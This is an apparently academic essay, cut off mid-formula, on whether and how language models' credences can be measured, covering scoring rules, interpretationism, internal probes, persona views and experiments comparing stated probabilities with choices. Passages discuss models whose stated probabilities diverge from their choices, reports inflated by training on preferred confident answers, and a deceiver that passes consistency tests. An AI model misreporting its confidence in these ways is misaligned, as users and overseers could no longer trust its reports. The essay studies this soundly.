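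Defenders of the accuracy view must justify preferring strictly proper rules without assuming the laws of probability. In 2009, Joyce argued that any coherent set of credences could be the right response to some evidence. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair should have a credence of ⅙ in each face. A good measure of accuracy should therefore not rank some other set of credences above a coherent set in every case. Norton replies that this assumes from the start that probabilities can't be outranked in this way, without assuming the same for any rival. People who doubt that credences must be probabilities have no reason to accept that assumption.

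Pettigrew describes another argument, which he and Williams based on Ramsey's remark that if someone is going to think the same way about all yellow toadstools, the best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is the proportion that are. So if a person has the same credence in three claims, two of which are true, the most accurate credence should be ⅔. Brier's rule gives this result, whereas a penalty equal to the distance from the truth gives 1, and one equal to the fourth power of that distance gives about 0.56. If the total penalty is also the sum of the penalties for the individual claims and changes smoothly with the credences, only strictly proper rules meet this requirement.

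This seems to be a better reply to Norton, because one can find Ramsey's remark plausible without having a theory of credence. It does not fully escape his objection, since proportions themselves obey the laws of probability. Norton also questions adding up penalties, asking why five errors of 0.1 should be exactly as bad as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) helps the defenders here by extending the theorem behind Joyce's argument to scores that are not sums. But the extended theorem still concerns strictly proper rules, so the reason for preferring them has to come from elsewhere.

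The accuracy view is attractive for language models because a credence can be accurate or inaccurate even if its owner wants nothing. The Zen monk can be right or wrong about the mountain even if he doesn't care about prizes. But a printed table of diabetes rates can also be accurate, and it has no credences. The accuracy view explains what makes credences good once we know who has them. To learn a model's credences from its reports, we would still need a reason to think that the reports reflect the credences.

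### Can a language model respond to a score?

Jessica Hullman's dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes fun of the arguments this question provokes. A speaker tries to present a study of how language models make medical decisions, but the audience objects to almost every term, beginning with "beliefs". When the speaker mentions scoring rules, someone calls out that models "can't respond to incentives!" The speaker answers that developers train them with scoring rules, although later training changes the result. Another listener suggests putting a proper scoring rule in the prompt, but the speaker doubts that a model would react to one, because models do not experience rewards as people do.

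The speaker and the audience seem to mean different things by "incentive". In the ordinary sense, an incentive is something a person wants and considers when deciding what to say, and the audience has good reason to doubt that a model has any. The speaker means a score that shaped the model during training, which it can do whether or not the model wants anything. Such a score could make it unnecessary for the model to care about the score, but only if it ties the model's numbers to the truth of the right claims.

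### The penalty in pretraining

*Pretraining* is the initial training in predicting the next token. Its penalty is the logarithmic rule, −ln of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, known in machine learning as "cross-entropy loss". The rule is strictly proper, so if 70% of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "Yes", the network gets the lowest expected penalty by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7.

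However, this penalty depends on how well the network predicts the next token, and a likely next token can complete a false statement. Many people have written that humans use only 10% of their brains. After the words "Humans use only", a network that predicts text well should give a high probability to "10%", even if other parts of its training text contain enough evidence to show that the claim is false. Similarly, when a text asks how likely a patient is to have diabetes, the penalty depends on the number the author wrote next, and it depends on the patient's blood test only if the author's number did.

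If the training text contains many exam questions followed by correct answers, predicting the letter "B" is much the same task as judging whether B is the right answer. The logarithmic rule then favours probabilities that match how often B is correct among questions the network cannot tell apart. This gives some reason to take answer-token probabilities seriously on exam questions, but a weaker one for questions that people rarely ask in that form or often answer wrongly.

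Drawing out a credence also differs from producing a good estimate. The doctor already has a credence, and the scoring rule gives her a reason to report it. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs have a low penalty, and this does not require the network to have an earlier opinion that it could report or conceal. Gneiting and Raftery separate these two uses of scoring rules. In prediction, a proper rule encourages a forecaster to be careful and honest, while in estimation it gives a statistician a quantity to minimise when fitting a model to data. Pretraining is estimation, so having a proper penalty does not show that the network's probabilities are honest reports of anything.

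Later training can also move the probabilities away from those pretraining favoured. In one common method, people compare answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it can favour saying "95%" whether or not the model is right 95% of the time.

### A score as a reward in later training

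Developers can instead use a scoring rule as the reward. For example, the model states a probability that a patient has diabetes, a program computes a penalty by comparing that probability with the diagnosis, and an algorithm changes the network to make low-penalty reports more likely. This penalty, unlike the one in pretraining, depends directly on whether the proposition is true.

Suppose the network cannot distinguish the records of 100 patients, 70 of whom have diabetes, and states the same probability *q* for all of them. Its average squared penalty is (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is the doctor's formula with a share of patients in place of her credence, so training should push the stated probability towards 0.7. Norton points out that Brier's own result was also about frequencies. A forecaster who gives the same forecast on many occasions scores best if that forecast equals the frequency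 with which the event happened. This result holds for any source of numbers, whether or not the source has beliefs.

Brier's rule favours an accurate confidence in whichever answer the model gives, so a model that also chooses its answer can score better with a wrong one. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its best answer to an exam question. If it gives this answer with a confidence of 0.7, its expected squared penalty is 0.21. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, the penalty is 0. Adding one point for a correct answer solves the problem, because the best answer then has an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, while the wrong one still has 0.

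This way of introducing a score into a language model comes closest to what the scoring view requires. After successful training, the stated probability depends on whatever the network has picked up about the patient that helps predict diabetes. Human forecasters also improve through feedback, and we don't usually think this makes their forecasts any less their own opinions. A forecaster also doesn't have to think about the score each time, since giving honest probabilities can become a habit.

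The same reported probability gets the same score whether or not it guides the rest of the model's behaviour. The network may have learned to report an estimate that it also uses for diagnoses and treatment advice. Or it may have learned separately to write suitable numbers after questions about probability, while its advice depends on something else. Experiments with such training can show whether the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but checking whether the model also acts on those probabilities requires comparing them with its other choices.

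### A score announced in the prompt

The easiest way to introduce a score is to tell the model about it. A prompt can say that the answer will receive a penalty equal to its squared error, and Yamin and colleagues tested a prompt of this kind. As with a described bet, whether anyone later calculates the score doesn't affect the answer.

The announcement can still change the answer. People who mention squared errors in the network's training texts may be more careful with probabilities than most. The model may also be able to work out that someone who wanted a low score would report their credence, and then write what that person would write. It is then unclear again whose credence the number expresses.

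A lack of change would also be hard to interpret. If a model outputs "70%" with and without the announcement, that may have been its best estimate all along, or the rule may not affect its answer. A further test could announce the plain distance as the penalty instead. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who wanted a low penalty should then report 1. A model that moved from 70% to 100% would show that it can work out which report suits which rule, but a student can do that in an exam on scoring rules without having anything to gain from the score in the question.

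## Credences as the best explanation of behaviour, and the sceptical answer

Betting and scoring both measure a credence from one kind of response, whereas *interpretationists* consider everything a system does. They hold that having certain beliefs and desires consists in behaving, in words and otherwise, in ways that those beliefs and desires would make rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes this view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, the doctor's credence in "this patient has diabetes" is the number that, together with suitable desires, best explains and predicts which tests she orders, what she prescribes and what she tells the family. Her willingness to buy a ticket at 0.60 is further evidence of her credence, but she would have it even if nobody sold such tickets.

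### Solving for Karl

The American philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about a person settle the mental ones, and was not proposing a research method. He answered with six common-sense principles about how beliefs, desires, words and actions are normally related.

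Two of these principles matter most for credences. Under the Principle of Charity, we should attribute to Karl the beliefs he ought to have, given his evidence and training, including any mistakes we would have made in his place. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this second principle in terms of degrees of belief, so that no alternative open to Karl has higher expected utility than what he does.

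Suppose the doctor must decide whether to start treatment before the blood test comes back. Let *m* be how bad it would be to leave a diabetic patient untreated, and *u* how bad it would be to treat a healthy one. With a credence of *c*, she expects to lose *cm* by waiting and (1 − *c*)*u* by treating, so she should treat if

*c* > *u* / (*u* + *m*)

If a doctor thinks a missed case is three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, she should treat when her credence that the patient has the disease is above 0.25, and if she thinks they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Her decision to treat could therefore come from a credence of 0.3 and a strong fear of missing a case, or from a credence of 0.6 and no such fear. Her decisions about other diseases narrow the possibilities by showing how much she fears missed cases in general. Under the Principle of Charity, we can also assume that her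 credence is roughly what the medical record supports.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the whole of his behaviour before working out what his words mean. At that stage, speech is only part of the behaviour to explain. Lewis criticised a method modelled on Davidson's for relying too heavily on language. On Lewis's approach, a chatbot's answer of "70%" has no special authority. If its treatment advice fits a probability of 0.2 much better, the interpreter has to weigh the advice against the answer.

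Interpretationism also gives a better account than the betting view of the short program that buys every ticket priced below 0.70. The program's prices stay the same whatever evidence it receives, so its one rule explains its behaviour completely, and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to the explanation. Lewis thought it well confirmed that almost every human being has some system of beliefs and desires that fits the principles, but he did not assume the same of everything else. Whether a language model has such a system is an open question.

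In one respect, a language model suits Lewis's problem better than Karl does. Nobody has a complete physical description of a human being, whereas a model's developers have every number in its network and can rerun it from the same starting point to see what it would have done with a different prompt. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism requires only the right patterns in behaviour as a whole, not consciousness or a separate internal item for each belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

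Some people find this standard too easy to meet. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to avoid claiming that a system we can interpret in this way has real beliefs or desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that by this standard even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in more than degree, and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

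The phrase "suitable desires" causes a more practical difficulty. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about models' dispositions to act inconclusive. In the 2024 version, they say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation, and that the way models play games suggests they might be. The treatment example shows why stability matters. If an interpreter can choose a new *m* and *u* for every answer, a recommendation to treat is compatible with any credence above 0. The recommendation can reveal a credence only if the goals stay fixed across many answers.

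Even then, there may be no single right number. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. He refused to believe that two different interpretations of Karl's beliefs could both fit perfectly, and said that a proof that they could would only show that we had overlooked a principle. If a chatbot's advice is somewhat inconsistent, the best interpretation may be only that its credence lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

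### Standards for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. They write that models have no clear preferences, act only by producing text and do no long-term planning. They therefore propose looking inside the network to see whether it represents claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and whether these representations determine what it writes. Systems that use tools and work through long tasks now provide much more behaviour to interpret, but it is still unclear what they prefer, if anything.

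A common tool for this is a *probe*, a separate program that receives some of the network's internal numbers while the network processes a sentence. The probe has to classify the sentence as true or false from these numbers alone. A successful probe may have detected a belief, or only something that tends to accompany truth. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for telling the difference, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

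*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right about matters where we would expect the model to know the truth. For credences, a strictly proper scoring rule can measure this. Accuracy is required because beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well, and mostly false ones would not. But on any list of settled facts, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

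*Coherence* means that the readings approximately obey the laws of logic and probability, extend to combinations of claims, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Researchers can test this even when nobody knows the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so the credences for the two must add up to 1. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that properties such as "most Westerners believe this" can also pass such tests, and found that a probing method based on consistency was fragile.

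*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the network works for cities, numbers and diseases. Without it, we could not trust a probe developed on geography to give a reading about the patient. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the internal pattern separating true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. But uniformity depends partly on the available tools, and better ones may find a common pattern where simple probes do not.

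*Use* means that the representation affects the output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher alters the network's internal numbers so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the model was using the representation. The test is hard to apply in general because true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly, so we need to know something about the model's aims to predict how changing a belief will affect its output.

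The standard of use therefore makes behaviour relevant again, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that any search for beliefs inside a model needs behavioural evidence. The most convincing experiment on credences would combine internal and behavioural evidence. Suppose a researcher found an internal quantity with a value of 0.7 for diabetes and raised it to 0.9. If the stated probability, the treatment advice and the choices between lotteries all changed to fit 0.9, this would be strong evidence that one state was guiding all of them.

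### Model, conversation or persona

It is also unclear what would have the credence. The model, meaning the network with its fixed parameters, is the obvious candidate, but it can take part in thousands of conversations at once, as a cautious doctor in one and a reckless gambler in another. Dung and Thormann (2026) deliberately leave open whether mental states would belong to the model, a running copy of it, a single conversation or something similar.

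In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Simon Goldstein describes a view that he and Harvey Lederman defend, on which each conversation is an agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is misguided to look for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. The forum post *Tools, agents, and sycophantic things* also treats each conversation separately, but only as a convenient way to explain and predict what a chatbot does.

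Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has set out a "persona selection model", according to which a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. On this view, the 70% could be the Assistant's credence rather than the language model's, much as a suspicion in a detective novel belongs to the detective and not the novelist.

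What the readouts measure depends on whether each conversation counts as a separate believer. Suppose the model reasons in writing in 100 conversations, and 70 end with a confident "Yes" and 30 with a confident "No". If each conversation is a separate believer, 70% is the share of believers who answered "Yes", and none of them has a credence of 0.7. If the model answers with a single word, however, all 100 conversations are identical until the program draws the word, so they could share a credence. Comparing a probability from one conversation with a decision from another also assumes a shared credence, which is reasonable if both prompts contain the same medical record and do not ask the model to play different characters.

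If credences belong to characters, some apparent contradictions are differences of opinion between them. A chatbot that writes "80%" as a cautious doctor and "60%" as a sceptical one may be playing two characters who are each coherent. But the network may still have an underlying estimate of its own. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a way to investigate this. The experimenters train the model Qwen3 to accept that "Qwen3" believes harmful chlorine gas is safe for humans. If the network only predicts what its character would say, it should call the gas safe when the prompt names the character Qwen3 and harmful when the prompt assigns another character. If it calls the gas safe under every prompt, the false belief seems to extend beyond the character.

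If a conversation consists of one question answered with one number, the model's credence has no chance to guide anything else. Lewis (1983) may help here. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he came to think that he should not have treated Karl in isolation from others of his kind. Similarly, an interpreter could consider how the same internal state guides advice in other conversations with the same network. When measuring credences, it is safest to attribute a credence to a model under a particular prompt, and then test how far it stays the same under other prompts.

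### Literal claims about states that may not exist

Keeling and Street begin their sceptical argument by asking what researchers mean when they say that a model is 70% confident. This doesn't seem to be shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about all sorts of subjects, not just about which word comes next. Nor does it seem to mean only that the model can produce a useful number, because researchers who want honest models warn against systems that merely imitate a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model can have a confidence of its own.

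Keeling and Street conclude that researchers generally mean these statements literally, as claims about states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. These states would be of the same kind as human credences, but in computer hardware instead of a brain. If models have no such states, the statements are all false.

This is a fair reading of the research on honesty, from which Keeling and Street take much of their evidence. It is less convincing when applied to researchers who would be satisfied with a well-calibrated elicited probability, and Keeling and Street allow that some may intend no more than this.

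They then ask whether the credences exist. A model's statement that it is 70% sure is weak evidence, because a model trained to mimic human language could produce it whether or not it has credences. They think it is more promising to ask what best explains a model's abilities. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language that are enough to predict the right words.

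Probes make it somewhat more plausible that language models have beliefs, since they show that the networks contain information about which sentences are true. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also succeed if the model had *desires* whose strength correlated with truth. Even if a model marks sentences as true or false in a belief-like way, those marks need not come in degrees, as credences do. They conclude that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences.

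Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use suggests how to make progress on both points. A stronger belief that the patient has diabetes should make the model more willing to recommend treatment, but a stronger desire for the patient to have it need not. To find out whether the state comes in degrees, researchers could change it by small amounts and see whether the model's choices switch at correspondingly different odds.

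Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are more sceptical still. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the chatbot's "70%" does not report a credence or anything else. But the doctor could still use the number as she uses a thermometer's reading, even though a thermometer has no intentions.

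### Randomness in the stated probability

Keeling and Street next suppose that models do have credences and ask whether the usual readouts would reveal them. They object that the program draws the stated probability at random, so a single report cannot directly indicate the credence.

A noisy measurement can still be useful, especially if it is repeated. If a model's reports scatter around its credence with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, about the spread of GPT-4's 100 estimates for the pneumonia case, the average of 100 independent reports has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Where the provider shows token probabilities, researchers can read off how likely the model was to give each number, without sampling.

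Keeling and Street accept much of this. They find it plausible that a model's credence is about 95% if it reports 95% most often and nearly always stays between 93% and 97%. They compare such a model to a person whose reports vary a little.

Averaging does not remove a constant error. If a scale always adds 5 kilos, the average of a hundred weighings will still be about 5 kilos too high. If later training has taught a network to write high numbers because people like confident answers, its reports may cluster around 90% even though its treatment advice fits a credence of 70%. The more serious objection is that we know of no mechanism that ties the reports to the credence, which would be a problem even if the reports never varied.

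### What temperature does to a frequency

The sampling frequency depends on settings that have nothing to do with the patient. The effect of the temperature *T* follows from the *softmax* formula, which turns the network's score *x*ₖ for each token *k* into a probability *p*ₖ. Here exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all tokens:

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

Changing the temperature from 1 to *T* has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the probability of "Yes" is

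0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

At a temperature of 2, the power is ½, and the probability of "Yes" is

√0.7 / (√0.7 + √0.3) ≈ 0.60

The same network therefore answers "Yes" in about 84, 70 or 60 runs out of 100, depending on the temperature. Keeling and Street object that if a model has credences, they should be part of the model and not depend on a setting the user chooses.

Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold *p*. In the example, top-*p* sampling with a threshold of 0.6 keeps only "Yes", so all 100 answers are "Yes" even at a temperature of 1.

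Keeling and Street suggest that the one non-arbitrary combination of settings is a temperature of 1 and a threshold of *p* = 1, which excludes nothing. Developers typically train networks at a temperature of 1, so the probabilities at that setting are the estimates the network learned. These settings remove the distortion, but Keeling and Street still see no positive reason why the frequency of "Yes" should reveal a credence.

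They describe only pretraining, where their choice of settings is reasonable. The case is weaker after training on people's ratings, because the probabilities then reflect what earns good ratings and no longer estimate how often a word comes next in some body of text.

Suppose that the raters give one point for a correct diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one. The network cannot tell apart the records of a group of patients, 70% of whom have diabetes, and it answers "Yes" with a probability of *s*. Its expected reward is

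0.7*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.4*s*

This is highest when *s* is 1, so training pushes the network towards answering "Yes" every time, even at a temperature of 1. The network may still contain the information that the odds are 70 to 30, but the sampling frequency no longer shows it. Developers may well have used a temperature of 1 in this training too, which would be a reason to choose that setting, but the frequencies still would not be estimates of anything.

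An interpretationist could instead choose the settings whose frequencies best predict the model's other choices. This would justify the settings without relying on how developers trained the network. But the best settings might differ from model to model, and perhaps no settings would yield good predictions.

### From answer words to propositions

Answer-token probabilities avoid the random draw, but using them requires what Keeling and Street call a *bridge principle*, a rule for converting the probabilities of words into credences in propositions. Suppose that the network gives these probabilities for the next word after "Does this patient have diabetes?":

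| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.48 |
| "yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.08 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "no" or "Nope" | 0.04 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.05 |
| Unrelated words | 0.03 |

According to the *simple bridge principle*, the model's credence is the probability it assigns to "Yes", which is 0.48. The principle fails because other words also affirm that the patient has diabetes. If the model moved some probability from "Yes" to "Absolutely", the principle would imply that the model had become less confident.

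The *additive bridge principle* sets the credence in a claim to the total probability of the words that affirm it, which is 0.56 for "has diabetes". The words that deny this claim total only 0.24, so the credences for "has diabetes" and "does not have diabetes" would add up to 0.80 instead of 1. Keeling and Street point out that networks always give some probability to words that neither affirm nor deny the claim, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke".

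The *normalised bridge principle* divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals. The result is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70, and the two credences now add up to 1. Unrelated words no longer affect the result, but the calculation also leaves out "Probably" and "Unsure", which express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street object that if "Yes" counts because of its meaning, "Probably" should count for the same reason.

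We could include "Probably", but then we have to combine the probability of the word with the degree of belief the word expresses. If "Yes" counts as 1, "No" as 0, "Unsure" as 0.5 and "Probably" as 0.7, the weighted average is 0.69. If "Probably" counts as 0.9 instead, the average is 0.71. The difference is small here but would be large if the network gave nearly all its probability to "Probably". Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two scales.

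Researchers often tell the model to answer only "Yes" or "No". If nearly all the probability then falls on these two words, the principles give almost the same number, so stray words are no longer a problem. But the instruction also rules out the word that might have best expressed the model's attitude, and it encourages a best guess instead of a graded answer.

A network can also give different probabilities for the answers to "Does this patient have diabetes?" and "Is it true that this patient has diabetes?", even though both questions concern the same proposition. A principle that uses only one wording favours it arbitrarily. Researchers could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think this average reveals the credence.

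Their counterexamples work against the principles as stated, because each principle exactly equates the credence with some combination of token probabilities. A weaker principle would be that, under a fixed prompt, a higher normalised probability is evidence of a higher credence. People also give somewhat different answers when a question is reworded, and we still attribute approximate credences to them. The counterexamples do not refute the weaker principle, but it needs evidence that the token probabilities vary with something that guides the model's other behaviour.

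### Which doubts experiments could remove

Experiments can measure how much a model's answers vary between runs, wordings and settings. If the variation is small, several of Keeling and Street's objections lose most of their practical importance. But if a harmless change of wording moves the answer from 30% to 80%, the model may have no definite credence.

Experiments can also look for the missing mechanism. Researchers can test whether a probability stated in one conversation predicts decisions in others, and whether altering an internal state shifts the stated probability and the decisions in the same direction. Positive results would provide the kind of rationale that Keeling and Street find lacking, at least for a particular model and readout.

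Experiments cannot decide whether a state with all the effects of a credence is a credence or only a quasi-credence. Keeling and Street note that the simplest way to make sense of credences in a computer is to accept *functionalism*, the view that mental states are functional states of a system, and to add that computations can realise the relevant states. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the chatbot believes the patient has diabetes, because one thinks belief requires consciousness and the other does not.

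## Whether stated probabilities match the model's choices

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how likely it is that her patient has kidney disease, and it answers "60%". In another conversation, given the same medical record, the chatbot advises against a screening test worth doing at any probability above 33%. On the betting view, the advice is the better guide to the chatbot's credence because it is a choice. On the scoring view, the 60% is the better guide, because a credence is what the chatbot would report under a suitable penalty for inaccuracy. An interpretationist looks for the number that best fits both answers and everything else the chatbot does.

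If the two answers match, there is much less disagreement between these views. A stated probability that predicts the model's choices in other conversations provides some of the information that a fair betting price would, even though nobody has placed a bet.

However, choices depend on preferences as well as beliefs, and nobody knows what a language model prefers, if it prefers anything. Yamin and colleagues deal with this by looking for patterns that must hold whatever the model prefers. Smolin and Wilder instead tell the model which preferences to apply.

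### Tests that work for any preferences

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 200 patients and recommends treating 100 of them. If 30% is its real degree of belief about every patient, its beliefs cannot explain why it chose those 100, and the treated patients should be ill about as often as the untreated ones. But if 45 of the treated patients are ill and only 15 of the untreated ones are, the model's choices must reflect information about the disease that its stated probabilities leave out.

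This reasoning does not depend on the model's preferences. A doctor who worries more about missing a case will treat more of these patients than one who worries more about unnecessary treatment, but neither has a reason to treat one patient with a 30% probability rather than another with the same probability. Yamin and colleagues call a report *sufficient* if the choice adds no information about the outcome once we know the report. They prove that honest reports are sufficient for anyone who roughly maximises expected utility, including people who choose partly at random or are reluctant to depart from a default. The same holds for people who mind losses more than they value gains.

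The remaining restriction is that the value of an action may depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model honestly gives old and young patients the same 30% chance of being ill, but the disease is more common among the old. If the model also gives more weight to missed cases in old patients, it will treat more of them, and treated patients will be ill more often than untreated ones. Yamin and colleagues exclude such preferences because, if the value of an action could depend on any detail of the medical record, preferences alone could explain every possible choice, without any beliefs.

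An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test, since its choices contain no information. The researchers therefore also require the choices to follow the order of the reported probabilities. With only two actions, the model must not treat less often as its stated probability rises. The requirement is harder to apply when the model can also decline to make a diagnosis, because a sensible model might decline more often as the probability rises from 10% to 40% and then less often as it rises to 90%.

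The ordering test handles this by giving each action a value between 0 and 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. For example, the diagnosis "healthy" could be 0, declining 0.5 and the diagnosis "ill" 1. The researchers sort the reported probabilities into five groups from lowest to highest and average the values of the chosen actions in each group. If the lowest group has 80% "healthy" and 20% declining, its average is 0.1. If the next has 50% "healthy", 40% declining and 10% "ill", its average is 0.3, a step up of 0.2. Since nobody knows the model's preferences, a program searches for the values that make the smallest step as large as possible. If that step is still negative, the average falls from at least one group to the next under any permitted preferences.

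Without further assumptions about preferences, such data can only show whether a model meets these two requirements. If it meets both, its reports and choices match those of some nearly rational agent that believes what it reports.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort. In four tasks, the models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, whether patients had diabetes or prediabetes, whether children had a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every question five times. The model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to.

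All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much information the choices added, the researchers trained a program to predict the disease from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the choice together. The table shows how much the choice reduced the program's average squared error, and the results of the ordering test and of a prompt that announced a score. All figures are averages over the four tasks.

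| Model | Error reduction from adding the choice | Smallest step in the ordering test | Spread when repeating the question | Difference after announcing a squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 0.05 | 11 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 0.06 | 9 points | 7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0.11 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 0.07 | 10 points | 22 points |

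Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That fits the diabetes results, where the choice reduced the error by less than 1% for every model except Llama (about 30%). It fits the heart disease results less well, where the choice reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek. So a model's stated probabilities may summarise its choices well for one disease and poorly for another.

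The models did better on the ordering test. Their choices clearly moved in order with their reports in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the data were compatible with an orderly pattern but could not rule out that some steps were flat. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the order. Llama's choices about crying infants were the most orderly, although on one of the researchers' measures they also contained the most information beyond its reports. A model's choices can therefore follow the order of its stated probabilities even when those probabilities leave out much of the information it has picked up.

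A failure of the sufficiency test is weaker evidence against a credence than it may seem, because the test assumes that the stated probability equals the credence, and stated probabilities vary by about 10 percentage points between runs. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that some patients are ill and 0.8 that others are, but happens to report 70% for all of them. It treats only the second group. If its credences are accurate, 80% of the treated patients are ill and 60% of the untreated ones are. The treatment choice then adds information about illness beyond the report, even though each patient's report and treatment come from the same credence.

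Recalibrating the reports to match the true frequencies did not help, because the test compares patients who have the same report, and recalibration gives these patients the same new number.

Yamin and colleagues say that passing both tests is closer to failing to refute a report than to showing that the model holds the belief, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. Even a very simple deception can pass. Suppose a doctor always reports half her credence and treats everyone for whom her credence is above 0.5. She looks exactly like an honest doctor who treats everyone for whom her credence is above 0.25. Her reports are still sufficient, because halving keeps the patients in the same order and gives different credences different reports.

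Announcing a squared-error score tested whether the reports depend on how the question presents the task. The announcement contains no medical information, so an honest report of a credence should stay the same. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, announcing the score changed the number about as much as asking again did. Llama's numbers moved by 22 points on average, and by 25 points on diabetes, compared with a usual spread of 4. At least one of Llama's two sets of reports must therefore be a poor guide to any credence it has. The other models' stability is compatible with honest reporting but does not establish it.

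Yamin and colleagues separately checked whether each model's stated probabilities agreed with one another. Models whose stated probabilities matched their choices well did not necessarily do well on this check.

### Telling the model what to prefer

If we could tell the doctor who halves her credences to treat every patient with a probability of at least 33%, we could easily detect the mismatch. She would treat patients for whom she had reported only 20%, because her actual credence for them is 40%. Smolin and Wilder use this idea by writing the preferences into the prompt.

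One of their prompts describes a bet that wins *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. For someone with a credence of *c*, the expected gain is

*cr* − (1 − *c*) = *c*(*r* + 1) − 1

This is positive if *c* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is therefore worth taking at any credence above 33.3%. If it wins 4, 9 or 19 points, the threshold falls to 20%, 10% or 5%.

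A second prompt tells the model that missing a case is *r* times as bad as screening a healthy patient, which implies the same threshold. A third states the threshold directly, for example by telling the model to recommend screening if the probability is at least 33.3%. Anyone who follows the instructions and cares only about the expected result should answer all three the same way.

Smolin and Wilder put such questions to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains with 500 cases each. In the first, the models decided whether patients needed screening for kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Every case had 16 questions. Three asked for a probability,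 one as a number, one on a five-point verbal scale and one as a choice among five ranges. Twelve asked for a decision with a threshold, using four thresholds in each of the three wordings, and one asked for a decision with no threshold.

The analysis treats the 16 answers to a case as noisy readings of one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. The stated probability scatters around *z*. For each yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" rises with *z* according to the formula

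ln(*P*(yes) / *P*(no)) = *α* + *β* ln(*z* / (1 − *z*))
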